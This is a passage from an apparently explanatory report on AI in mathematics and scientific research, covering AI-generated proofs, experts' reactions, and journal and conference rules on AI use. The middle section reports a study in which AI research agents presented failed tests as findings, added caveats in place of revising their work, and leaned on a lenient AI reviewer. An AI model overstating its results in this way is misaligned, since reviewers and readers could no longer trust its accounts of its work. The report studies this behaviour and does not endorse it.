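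Supporters consider these flaws minor compared with the achievement. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a human who produced the result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, would instantly win a Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

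More than two dozen Fields medallists signed the open letter "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. Mathematicians have long used solved problems to measure progress in understanding, because until recently people had to understand a problem deeply to solve it. A model can now provide a solution without that understanding. Tao also warns of proofs arriving faster than people can review them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

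The start-up Axiom pairs Lean proofs, which a computer can check, with versions that people can read, and some of its work has passed peer review, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports. Later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics, is well founded, but it has kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with them. Other people have only the company's word for the result until they can read the proof or run a check on it.

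### Research that only experts can check

Much of science has nothing like Lean to check results. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on two open machine learning questions from papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for the model and separate funds for experiments, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions.

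The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging computers, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce every result. But they were poor judges of what would count as an answer. In one run the agent set aside 42 hours to explore the question but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small data sets and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer complained of "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no useful signal existed.

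The agents could ask other AI programs to review their drafts, and got many of the same criticisms that the experts later made. They added caveats instead of changing the research. One review program was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results, so this was not reward hacking in the usual sense. It looks more like poor judgment than a wrong objective, although an agent that relies on a favourable review in this way has begun to confuse getting a good review with doing good research.

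These results do not show that AI can do mathematics but not other research. OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of its problems, and a system with that record would fail on both of two randomly chosen problems 82% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, used a different model, and relied on reviewers who knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Sorting good results from bad does take more work for papers like these than for proofs. A computer can check thousands of generated proofs and discard the invalid ones, but an expert would need to spend days on each paper.

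### Rules for authors and reviewers

Journals' first rules on AI dealt with authorship. In January 2023 *Nature* and its sister journals said that a language model cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and asked researchers to report how they had used one. The preprint archive arXiv, where scientists post papers before review, adopted similar rules that year. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them easy to produce in bulk.

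Conferences disagree about reviewers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* describes these policies for 2026:

| Conference | Policy |
|---|---|
| CVPR | Reviewers may not use a language model to write reviews |
| ICLR | Reviewers must disclose any use and take responsibility for the content |
| AAAI | Organisers add an AI-written review at the first stage and use AI to summarise discussions |
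| ICML | Authors can get feedback from an AI tool before the deadline |

Bans and disclosure rules are hard to enforce when two detectors can give results as different as 24% and 5% for the same reviews. Relying on either could easily lead to an accusation against an honest reviewer who writes stiffly or used a model only to correct grammar. Rules about responsibility avoid this problem, because an editor can hold an author responsible for an invented reference without knowing where it came from.

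An independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI consulted the group before its October release but published the prompts for only ten of the results. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI* reports that the group had also objected to companies testing closed models on hard research problems at all. OpenAI has continued such tests.

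The easiest improvement would be to screen references with software when authors submit a paper, as Liu and colleagues suggested courts do with legal filings. The software would sometimes flag an obscure but genuine source, so a person should check each warning before anyone rejects the paper. Reviewers could then spend their time judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions, which can't be checked against a database.
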